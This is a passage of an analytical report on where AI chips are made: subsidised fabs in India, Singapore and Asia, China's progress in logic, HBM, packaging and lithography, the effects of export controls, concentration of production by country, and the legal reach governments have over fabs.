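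The most important project is a fab in Dholera, also in Gujarat. The Tata Group, India's largest conglomerate, is building it with technology from Powerchip (PSMC), a Taiwanese maker of mature chips. The fab should cost about $11 billion and have a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month at 28nm and older nodes. The government had hoped for the first chips by the end of 2026. Dholera is a planned industrial city with plenty of empty land, and Gujarat, the home state of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, has offered generous subsidies.

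Tung lists ten approved projects and four that investors have deferred. Most of the ten are assembly plants, which cut finished wafers into dies, put them in protective packages and test them. An assembly plant costs much less than a fab, needs less water and power, and employs more people per dollar invested. It can also open sooner. Micron's plant in Gujarat opened in early 2026, less than three years after the company announced it.

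A fab also needs a manufacturing process, and few companies will sell one. Foxconn left a $19.5 billion chip venture with Vedanta, an Indian mining company, in 2023 after the partners struggled to find a technology supplier. Tata paid Powerchip for a process, but Powerchip doesn't have a leading-edge one.

India's new plants will not enable it to make AI chips. Dholera's process is too old for the logic die, and ordinary assembly cannot replace the advanced packaging these chips need. Indian engineers already design a large share of the world's chips for foreign companies, so India has more influence over AI chips through its designers than it will through its new plants.

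### Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf

Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry partly owned by TSMC, is building a $7.8 billion fab in Singapore with the Dutch chipmaker NXP to make mature chips at 40nm and older. Micron's $7 billion packaging plant there matters more for AI because it will assemble HBM. Micron broke ground in January 2025 and expected the plant to add substantially to its HBM packaging from 2027.

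Malaysia has assembled chips since the 1970s. Intel has spent years building an advanced packaging plant in Penang, which could join logic dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if Intel found customers for that service. No Gulf country has a leading-edge fab under construction.

### The main sites compared

| Site | What it makes or will make | Main public support | Start of production | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
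| TSMC Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2nm logic | Tax credits: 25% on research, 5% on equipment | Late 2025 | Running and expanding |
| TSMC Chiayi, Taiwan | Advanced packaging | Tax credits on spending that qualifies | 2026 or earlier | First plant running |
| SK Hynix Yongin, South Korea | Memory | 20% tax credit | 2027 | Under construction |
| Samsung Yongin, South Korea | Logic and memory, nodes not fixed | 20% tax credit and a prepared site | After 2028 | Preparing the site |
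| Southwestern cluster, South Korea | Memory | Tax credit, land, power and water | 2030 target | Announced |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab, Japan | 28nm and 22nm logic | Up to ¥476 billion | Late 2024 | Running |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab, Japan | 3nm logic | ¥732 billion planned | December 2028 | Under construction |
| Rapidus Chitose, Japan | 2nm logic | ¥2.6 trillion | By March 2028, AI chips later | Trial line |
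| Tata Dholera, India | Logic at 28nm and older | Half the cost, plus state aid | Late 2026 target | Under construction |

Governments with weaker chip industries pay a larger share of the cost. Taiwan gives TSMC 5% of the price of its equipment, South Korea gives 20%, Japan has offered TSMC between a third and a half of the cost of its fabs, and India covers half or more. The Indian plant, which gets the largest share, will be the least advanced of those listed, along with TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto.

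## How far has China got with its own supply of AI chips?

Most governments that subsidise fabs want to attract TSMC, Samsung or Micron, but China's government wants to do without them. Chinese companies now supply more than half of the AI chips sold in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). But their chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and many contain foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

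### Money and pressure

China's national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, about $95 billion, is more than twice what the CHIPS Act set aside for American plants. But the fund buys shares and hopes to get its money back, so its investment is worth less to a company than a grant of the same size.

Cities invest too. Hefei, in eastern China, helped found the memory maker CXMT, and an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen has backed several firms linked to Huawei. In 2025 some local governments reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power to do the same work.

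The government also finds customers for Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese toolmakers, with exceptions where no Chinese tool was good enough. Officials are pushing for Chinese vendors to meet up to 80% of the country's demand for AI chips, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* in Tom's Hardware.

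SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips mainly in Shanghai. Its big new fabs in Beijing, Shenzhen and Tianjin are mostly for mature chips. CXMT makes memory in Hefei and Beijing, and a smaller company, XMC, makes some in Wuhan. Huawei is building its own fabs with SiCarrier, a toolmaker it backs. In 2025 The Decoder reported a forecast that these plants could match or exceed SMIC's capacity within a year, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend heavily on SMIC.

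### Logic dies

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC 3nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI puts N+3 in the 5nm to 7nm class and expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser.

SMIC has no EUV machines. It uses immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that shines light with a wavelength of 193nm through a thin layer of water. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows roughly from this formula:

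half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on how well the fab controls the process. With an aperture of 1.35 and a k of 0.28, which is close to the practical limit, the half-pitch is 40nm, so the lines are 80nm apart. The finest wires in a 7nm-class chip are only about 40nm apart. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5nm.

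A fab with only DUV machines has to build up the pattern in stages, which is called multipatterning. One method is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the missing ones in the gaps. If the second exposure is a few nanometres off, neighbouring wires may touch. Another method is to coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two narrower lines in its place. Repeating this gives four lines, but the fab needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a break. TSMC made its first 7nm chips without EUV in 2018, so multipatterning works commercially at that node, but it gets much harder below 7nm.

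Each extra stage is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 difficult layers and each exposure succeeds 99% of the time. About 82% of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 55% work with three. The extra exposures also take up machine time, so a fab with the same number of lithography machines finishes fewer wafers and each one costs more.

Yield falls as dies get larger. Epoch AI calculates that if a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%, an 800-square-millimetre die with the same density of defects has a yield of 12%. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. On the same assumptions, the yield of each die would rise from about 18% to 35%.

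Even so, logic is probably not Huawei's main bottleneck. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that memory was. A summary of their report gives SMIC's advanced capacity as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer fits roughly 140 Ascend 950 dies, so a 35% yield would give about 50 good ones. At that yield, Huawei would need 60,000 wafers to make 1.5 million two-die chips, about 8% of a year's output at the 2026 rate. However, 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes fab capacity as a serious bottleneck alongside memory, and Huawei's phones and other Chinese designers need the same wafers.

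### Memory

CXMT has only recently begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Wafers take months to become finished chips, so most of the 2026 increase will not add to the supply of finished chips until 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that this ratio should fall to 11 by 2028.

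Huawei has covered the shortage with foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Smugglers bring in more. Huawei also designed one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, to use a cheaper and slower kind of memory, probably from CXMT. It handles the part of running an AI model that needs a lot of calculation but relatively little data from memory.

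If CXMT's expansion succeeds, it will become the fourth large maker of HBM. Oversight proposals tend to assume there are only three. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes three when it explains why governments could monitor chip production.

### Packaging

Packaging is the step in AI chip production where China is strongest. Foreign chip companies have sent work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and American controls don't cover much of the equipment. The main uncertainty is yield. As Huawei puts more dies and memory into each package, one bad connection wastes a larger number of expensive parts.

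Huawei wants packaging to make up for SMIC's older processes. In May it said that a technique called LogicFolding would let it make 1.4nm chips by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The 1.4nm name is misleading, because Huawei plans to stack layers of 5nm-class logic so that the stack has as many transistors per square millimetre as a flat 1.4nm chip. Epoch AI points out that such a stack would still use more power, cost more and have a lower yield. Phone chips are a good place to start stacking because they are small and run cool, but an AI chip produces hundreds of watts of heat. The first Ascend AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to stack logic made on a 1.6nm process.

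China can buy most of the machines for bonding two layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But export controls cover some tools that Huawei would need for three or more layers, which its 2031 target probably requires.

### Lithography

China's first problem is getting enough DUV machines. Dutch rules restrict sales of ASML's better ones, and multipatterning increases the number a fab needs. According to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (Tom's Hardware), a state-backed company in Shanghai has started mass-producing an immersion DUV machine, with SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong as its first customers. The company aims to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to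 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), and the first Chinese machines are for testing. A bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from selling to those three customers or servicing the machines they already have. Over the next few years, losing that servicing could hurt them more than the 25 planned Chinese machines would help.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. Citing Reuters, TrendForce (2025) reported that China had completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML systems. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and James reported that it still had not in August 2026. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The optics, which ASML gets from Germany, are among the hardest parts to copy, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to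 Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's newer machines use about 500 watts. At 15 watts, each exposure takes about thirty times as long, which is far too slow for a fab. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

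These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because making a few chips in a laboratory is much easier than running a machine all day in a fab. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. China may be faster, because it knows the technology works and has hired former ASML engineers. It still seems very unlikely that a Chinese EUV machine will be in mass production before 2030.

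### How much computing power does China make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table breaks down the total by the source of the memory. The H100-equivalents for each chip are approximate and based on Epoch AI's figures for the chip's speed.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
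| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

More than 40% of the computing power therefore depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In the last quarter of 2025, it accounted for 65.5% of the computing power shipped by five large designers, including Huawei, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If that share holds, world output in 2026 will be about 35 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces. China's total would then be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's, rising to about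 5% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei.

Chinese sales figures give a very different impression. Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million of the 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. In autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). These figures don't account for differences in chip performance, and they exclude the much larger market outside China.

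Analysts also disagree about how good each chip is. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100, while Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200. The number format probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI compares the two chips on 8-bit calculations, but the Ascend can also do less precise 4-bit calculations at twice the speed, which the H100 cannot. Software also reduces the performance Huawei's customers get. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

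The production figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI bases its figures for Huawei's past production on outside analysts' estimates. It infers the amount of smuggled HBM partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. Yields are also secret. But none of these uncertainties is large enough to account for a 25-fold gap with Nvidia.

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia could narrow later. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's output today, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

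### Do export controls slow China or speed it up?

The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 not to sell EUV machines to China. It has also restricted sales to China of AI chips since 2022 and of HBM since December 2024. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, argue that these controls limit the quality of Huawei's chips and the number it can make. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

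Critics of export controls argue, as Sastry and colleagues warned, that the controls give China a reason to replace American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to do more with less computing power. It also cites a concern that American companies will lose the Chinese revenue that pays for their research, but mentions a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

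A game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues (2026), in which each side chooses its best response to what the other is likely to do, supports part of each argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports their finding that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow evasion to continue. Controls work best when governments choose carefully where to enforce them and exporters can afford to comply. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show whether today's controls are too strict or too lenient.

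Huawei's output grew from about 507,000 AI chips in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025, but much of that growth relied on foreign parts rather than domestic substitutes. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, and it had a stockpile of Korean memory. The United States could have prevented much of this growth with better enforcement and less advance warning of its controls, so the 2024 controls were too lenient in Yoon and colleagues' terms.

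China has also made the most progress where it can still buy foreign equipment, such as in packaging, and the least in EUV, where the restrictions are oldest. If controls mainly sped up China's progress, EUV should be further along after eight years. CXMT's expansion is better evidence for the critics, since the loss of Korean HBM gave it guaranteed customers. However, memory makers everywhere are expanding to meet AI demand, and China set up the Big Fund eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, so some of this would have happened anyway.

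Much of the dispute over export controls comes from measuring different things, namely China's computing power and the independence of its chip industry. Without controls, Huawei could order 3nm dies from TSMC and HBM from SK Hynix, as its American rivals do. China would have far more computing power, but SMIC and CXMT would have fewer customers and less reason to improve. Controls can therefore leave China with both fewer AI chips and a more independent industry. Until about 2030, the loss of computing power looks like by far the larger effect. In the 2030s, critics of the controls may have a stronger case, especially if China gets EUV machines into mass production, because the United States and its allies could then do much less to limit how many AI chips it makes.

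## How much will the new fabs change where AI chips come from?

Most AI chips will probably still pass through Taiwan in 2030. By then the new plants should have moved a noticeable share of logic-die production to the United States, along with some packaging and a little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Many of the subsidised fabs in Europe, Japan and India won't make any part of an AI chip.

### Sorting the plants

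| What the plant could add to an AI chip | New or expanding plants |
|---|---|
| Logic dies at 5nm or better | TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona; TSMC Kumamoto, second fab; Samsung Taylor; Intel Arizona and Ohio; Rapidus |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; SK Hynix Indiana; Micron in Idaho, New York, Hiroshima and Singapore |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC Chiayi and Arizona; Amkor Arizona; Intel Penang; Silicon Box Novara |
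| Nothing | ESMC and Infineon in Dresden; STMicroelectronics in Crolles and Catania; TSMC Kumamoto, first fab; GlobalFoundries New York; Tata Dholera; Vanguard Singapore |

The plants in the bottom row may still make power chips for AI servers, but nothing that goes inside the AI chip's package. ESMC plans to make 40,000 wafers a month, Dholera 50,000, and the first Kumamoto fab 45,000 (cut from 55,000), for a total of about 135,000. For comparison, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported that TSMC's entire 3nm output could reach 180,000 a month this autumn.

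The share of public money going to plants that can't contribute to a leading AI chip varies a lot. In the US, GlobalFoundries got about 5% of the $28 billion in grants that the government agreed in 2024 with Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, SK Hynix and Amkor. Counting the Japanese financing for its New York fabs would raise that to almost half. In Japan, the first Kumamoto fab accounts for about 11% of the aid given or planned for TSMC, Rapidus and Micron's Hiroshima expansion. In the EU, such plants received almost 90% of the money in five of the largest awards, and in India they make up all of the major projects.

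A plant in one of the top three rows could help make AI chips, but its owner may use it for other chips. Intel mostly makes its own processors, and Micron may fill its American fabs with ordinary memory. AMD (2026) has tested server processors made at TSMC's Arizona fab and plans to make the next generation there at 2nm, but these are general-purpose processors, not AI chips.

### What AI chips used in 2025

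In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its 3nm to 5nm logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's more detailed model puts the shares slightly lower, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic.

The detailed model starts with how many chips each company sold, which Epoch AI estimates mainly from revenue. It adds finished and half-finished chips that were not yet sold, and multiplies the total by the number of parts in each chip, allowing for the ones that fail. It then divides by an estimate of world supply. For logic, that estimate comes from TSMC's accounts. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is 400,000 wafers at roughly $20,000 each. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5nm and better, so world supply was about 445,000 wafers.

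TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry analysts, who put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars and compares it with a world market of $35 billion.

Because none of these inputs is exact, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values and reports a range as well as a middle estimate. The difference between 12% and 10% for logic probably comes mostly from timing, because the first estimate compares AI chips with wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025, while the detailed model includes the larger output of late 2025. Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan, for instance, put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. Epoch AI's 3nm wafer counts for 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip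 research firm. If SemiAnalysis is right, Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share of logic is slightly too low. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures than its quarterly ones, and it doesn't track smaller designers such as Meta and Tesla.

The gap between 10% and 90% is far too large for these uncertainties to explain, so another leading-edge logic fab would have added very few AI chips in 2025. Designers who wanted more logic wafers could easily outbid phone companies for them, because logic was only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI. They couldn't get more packaging or HBM this way, because AI chips already used nearly all of both. The expansions that mattered most for AI that year were therefore TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan and the memory fabs in South Korea.

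### The rush for 3nm in 2026

That changed within a year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, puts AI's share of TSMC's 3nm output at just under 60% in 2026. It forecasts 86% in 2027, which would leave very little for phones and personal computers.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they cover only 3nm and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI systems. AI's share of all wafers at 5nm and better is lower. But the increase is real, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their AI chips to 3nm at about the same time. In 2025, Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than the AI chips of all four designers combined.

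By March, Chiam and colleagues considered logic wafers a tighter limit than packaging. TSMC has to build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. It could instead shift wafers from phones to AI. Shifting a quarter of the phone industry's 3nm wafers in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips, but those would also need HBM, which is scarce too.

New 3nm fabs therefore matter for AI in a way they didn't in 2025. TSMC is adding three. The Tainan fab will open first, followed by Arizona and then Kumamoto, which will start small.

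The move to 3nm may reduce Arizona's share of new AI logic dies until TSMC's 3nm fab there opens in the second half of 2027. TSMC's only running fab in Arizona makes 4nm wafers, which suit Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not their successor, Rubin. Blackwell was still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, but Arizona's share could fall as Rubin takes over. TSMC was due to start moving equipment into the 3nm fab in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Since a wafer takes months to process and package, few AI chips from that fab are likely to reach data centres before 2028.

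### Why Arizona's dies go to Taiwan

In 2025, TSMC's first Arizona fab delivered chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD, and the chips then went to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025). TSMC had no packaging plant in Arizona, and all the large CoWoS packaging lines were in Taiwan. A Blackwell die made in Phoenix for a data centre in Texas therefore goes to Taiwan and back.

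The main drawback of packaging Arizona's wafers in Taiwan is that a war or an earthquake there could stop it. The Arizona fab could then keep making Nvidia's dies, but no one could turn most of them into working AI chips. Flying the wafers to Taiwan adds almost nothing to the cost, because a finished 4nm wafer is worth about $18,500 and weighs little more than 100 grams.

TSMC had reason to build the fab first, because a packaging plant needs a steady supply of dies and one small fab provides few. In mid-2025, TSMC was still reviewing where to put its Arizona packaging plants. At the time, it planned to use the first one for SoIC, a way of stacking dies directly on top of one another, so CoWoS work would have stayed in Taiwan even after the plant opened.

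TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant should now open by 2029 and offer CoWoS as well as stacking, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). A year earlier, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) gave 2028 as the target for both planned plants.

Amkor may get there first, since its plant in nearby Peoria should start production in 2028. In June 2026, TSMC agreed to buy packaging and testing from Amkor for ten years (Amkor, 2026). The announcement of the deal gave no volumes and didn't name CoWoS, though TSMC had listed it among the likely methods in an earlier agreement with Amkor.

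So the packaging gap should start to close in 2028 and shrink further from 2029, if both companies keep to their schedules. Some dies could be packaged outside Taiwan sooner. Nvidia has already used Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China, and Google and Amazon are starting to use EMIB, Intel's rival to CoWoS.

Taiwan will have a newer packaging method by then. TSMC plans to mass-produce CoPoS in Chiayi from about the end of 2028. CoPoS replaces the round wafer with a square panel that holds nine to twelve chips instead of four, according to TrendForce. TSMC's 2025 plan also included CoPoS for its second Arizona packaging plant, but Arizona will probably get it after Taiwan, as it does with new process nodes.

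### How large will the American share be?

In May 2024, BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's logic capacity below 10nm by 2032, up from none in 2022. Since then, Intel has delayed its Ohio fabs by several years, while TSMC has quadrupled its Arizona budget.

As a rough estimate, the US might make about 7% of the world's 5nm, 3nm and 2nm wafers today. At the end of 2026, TSMC should be making about 180,000 wafers a month at 3nm and 100,000 at 2nm. It made about 190,000 a month at 5nm in late 2025. If that combined 470,000 is 90% of the world total, the world makes about 520,000 a month. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 a month, or about 4% of the world total, and Intel's American fabs might add the other 3%.

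If the American share were growing steadily towards 28% in 2032, it would be about 11% by now. New fabs add capacity in large steps, so being a few points behind in 2026 doesn't mean much. But to reach 28%, the share would have to quadruple in six years while Taiwan is also expanding. In July, TSMC said it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

A more recent forecast is about as optimistic as the 2024 one. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reports a TrendForce projection made after TSMC raised its Arizona budget to $165 billion. TrendForce expected TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs to start mass production between 2026 and 2028, but the third is now due by about 2030. So 20% looks closer to the best case than the most likely one, even though TSMC has since added another $100 billion.

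### Shares by country

Micron's share of HBM sales gives a rough idea of how much HBM is made outside South Korea, because Micron's main HBM plants are in Taiwan and Japan, and SK Hynix and Samsung make nearly all the rest in South Korea. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in the quarter that ended in August 2025. That was about 22% of the world market, which was about $9 billion a quarter on Epoch AI's figures.

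The table combines these figures with rougher guesses, especially for packaging. The final column is a concentration index, explained below.

| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | Japan | Elsewhere | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic at 5nm or better, 2026 | 86% | 5% | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Logic at 5nm or better, about 2030 | 70% | 6% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.53 |
| HBM, 2025–26 | 11% | 77% | 0% | 11% | 1% | 0.62 |
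| HBM, about 2030 | 5% | 73% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Packaging for AI chips, 2026 | 95% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0.90 |
| Packaging for AI chips, about 2030 | 75% | 2% | 15% | 1% | 7% | 0.59 |

The 2030 logic figures use TrendForce's 20% for the United States, but TrendForce may not define "advanced" as 5nm or better. The HBM figures assume that Micron roughly keeps its share of the market outside China and makes about half of its HBM in America, and that Chinese companies reach about 6%. The packaging figures assume that American plants can package a share of the world's AI chips equal to three-quarters of the country's share of logic capacity. That would be a big achievement for plants that are only due to open in 2028 and 2029.

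### A concentration index

To calculate the index, square each country's share and add up the results:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one country makes everything, the index is 1. If two countries split production 90/10, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A 60/25/10/5 split gives about 0.44. Competition authorities use the same calculation for companies and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. An index of 0.82 is equivalent to about 1.2 countries, and 0.44 to 2.3. On the table's estimates, logic rises from the equivalent of 1.3 countries to 1.9 by 2030, packaging from 1.1 to 1.7, and HBM from 1.6 to 1.8.

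The sources of HBM change least because South Korea is expanding as well. Micron's American fabs would mostly shift part of the company's production away from Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix's Indiana plant doesn't affect the HBM figures because its memory dies will come from South Korea.

The index depends much more on Taiwan's share than on the small shares. Splitting the last tenth of today's logic capacity differently between Samsung and Intel barely changes it. If the United States reached only 12% of logic capacity by 2030 and Taiwan kept the difference, the logic index would be 0.63 instead of 0.53. If American packaging reached only 5%, again with Taiwan keeping the rest, the packaging index would be 0.73 instead of 0.59.

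### What the index misses

An index of concentration by country can fall sharply without any new company entering the market. Most of the new American capacity belongs to TSMC. If TSMC still has 90% of leading-edge logic capacity in 2030, the same index calculated by company would be about 0.82, close to its value today.

The index also treats each step separately, but an AI chip needs all three. If Taiwan still packages 75% of AI chips in 2030, at least that share will pass through Taiwan, and probably more, since some chips packaged elsewhere will contain Taiwanese dies. HBM would limit chips made entirely in the United States to about 10% of the world's supply, even if they could use every American logic die and packaging line. The real figure would be lower, because phones and ordinary processors will take many of the logic wafers.

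Capacity at "5nm or better" includes nodes that AI chip designers are moving away from. A country could have 20% of this capacity in 2030 but make a much smaller share of the dies in that year's best AI chips.

Finally, the index treats a given share of production the same in every country, though Japan, for example, is far more likely than China to cooperate with American export controls. It also doesn't cover earlier steps such as EUV lithography, where ASML has no competitor.

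## What can a government demand of a fab, at home and abroad?

American fabs make perhaps 7% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, but American law covers nearly all the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A government can control a fab through the land it stands on, the chips it makes or the machines inside it. Control over chips and machines works across borders, so a government can have a lot of power over a foreign fab even if its officials never enter it.

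### The land

Governments have the most power over fabs on their own territory. They issue permits and can inspect sites, get court orders for company records, hold goods at the border and prosecute managers who lie to officials. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

A government can take control of a chipmaker, but doing so can disrupt the supply of chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to issue an order giving itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of mature chips based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, which finished most of the company's chips. The Dutch had no legal power over that plant, and after carmakers ran short of chips, they suspended the order in November.

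Subsidies let a government ask for more than its ordinary laws allow, because the company has to accept the terms to get the money. A company that takes a CHIPS Act grant promises not to expand significantly in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 regulations prohibit building new fabs there or adding floor space that raises an existing fab's capacity by more than 5%. They exempt mature chips if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. A company that breaks the promise can lose the whole grant, and the tax credit has a similar condition.

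When Samsung took $4.7 billion from the US government for its plants in Texas, it accepted a limit on the size of its flash memory plant in Xi'an, China. Samsung can still replace old machines there with better ones if it can get export licences for them.

### The chip

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 Washington used a version of it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and since October 2022 another version has covered AI chips in general.

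Suppose TSMC makes a Rubin chip for Nvidia in Tainan. Regulators first test its performance by multiplying the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,832. Rubin scores far above the main threshold of 4,800.

The second test is how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if either the chip or an essential machine in the fab is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. TSMC's fabs use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American companies, so the chip qualifies even if it never enters the United States. A foundry would struggle to avoid this. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce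 Department that runs export controls, describes exceeding the performance thresholds without American technology as "extremely challenging".

The chip is now subject to American export law anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept that reach when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the buyer.

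| Who gets the Rubin chip | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | Yes, and officials will normally refuse |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the seller files reports |
| A German data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes, since November 2026 |
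| A German data centre with no Chinese customers | No |

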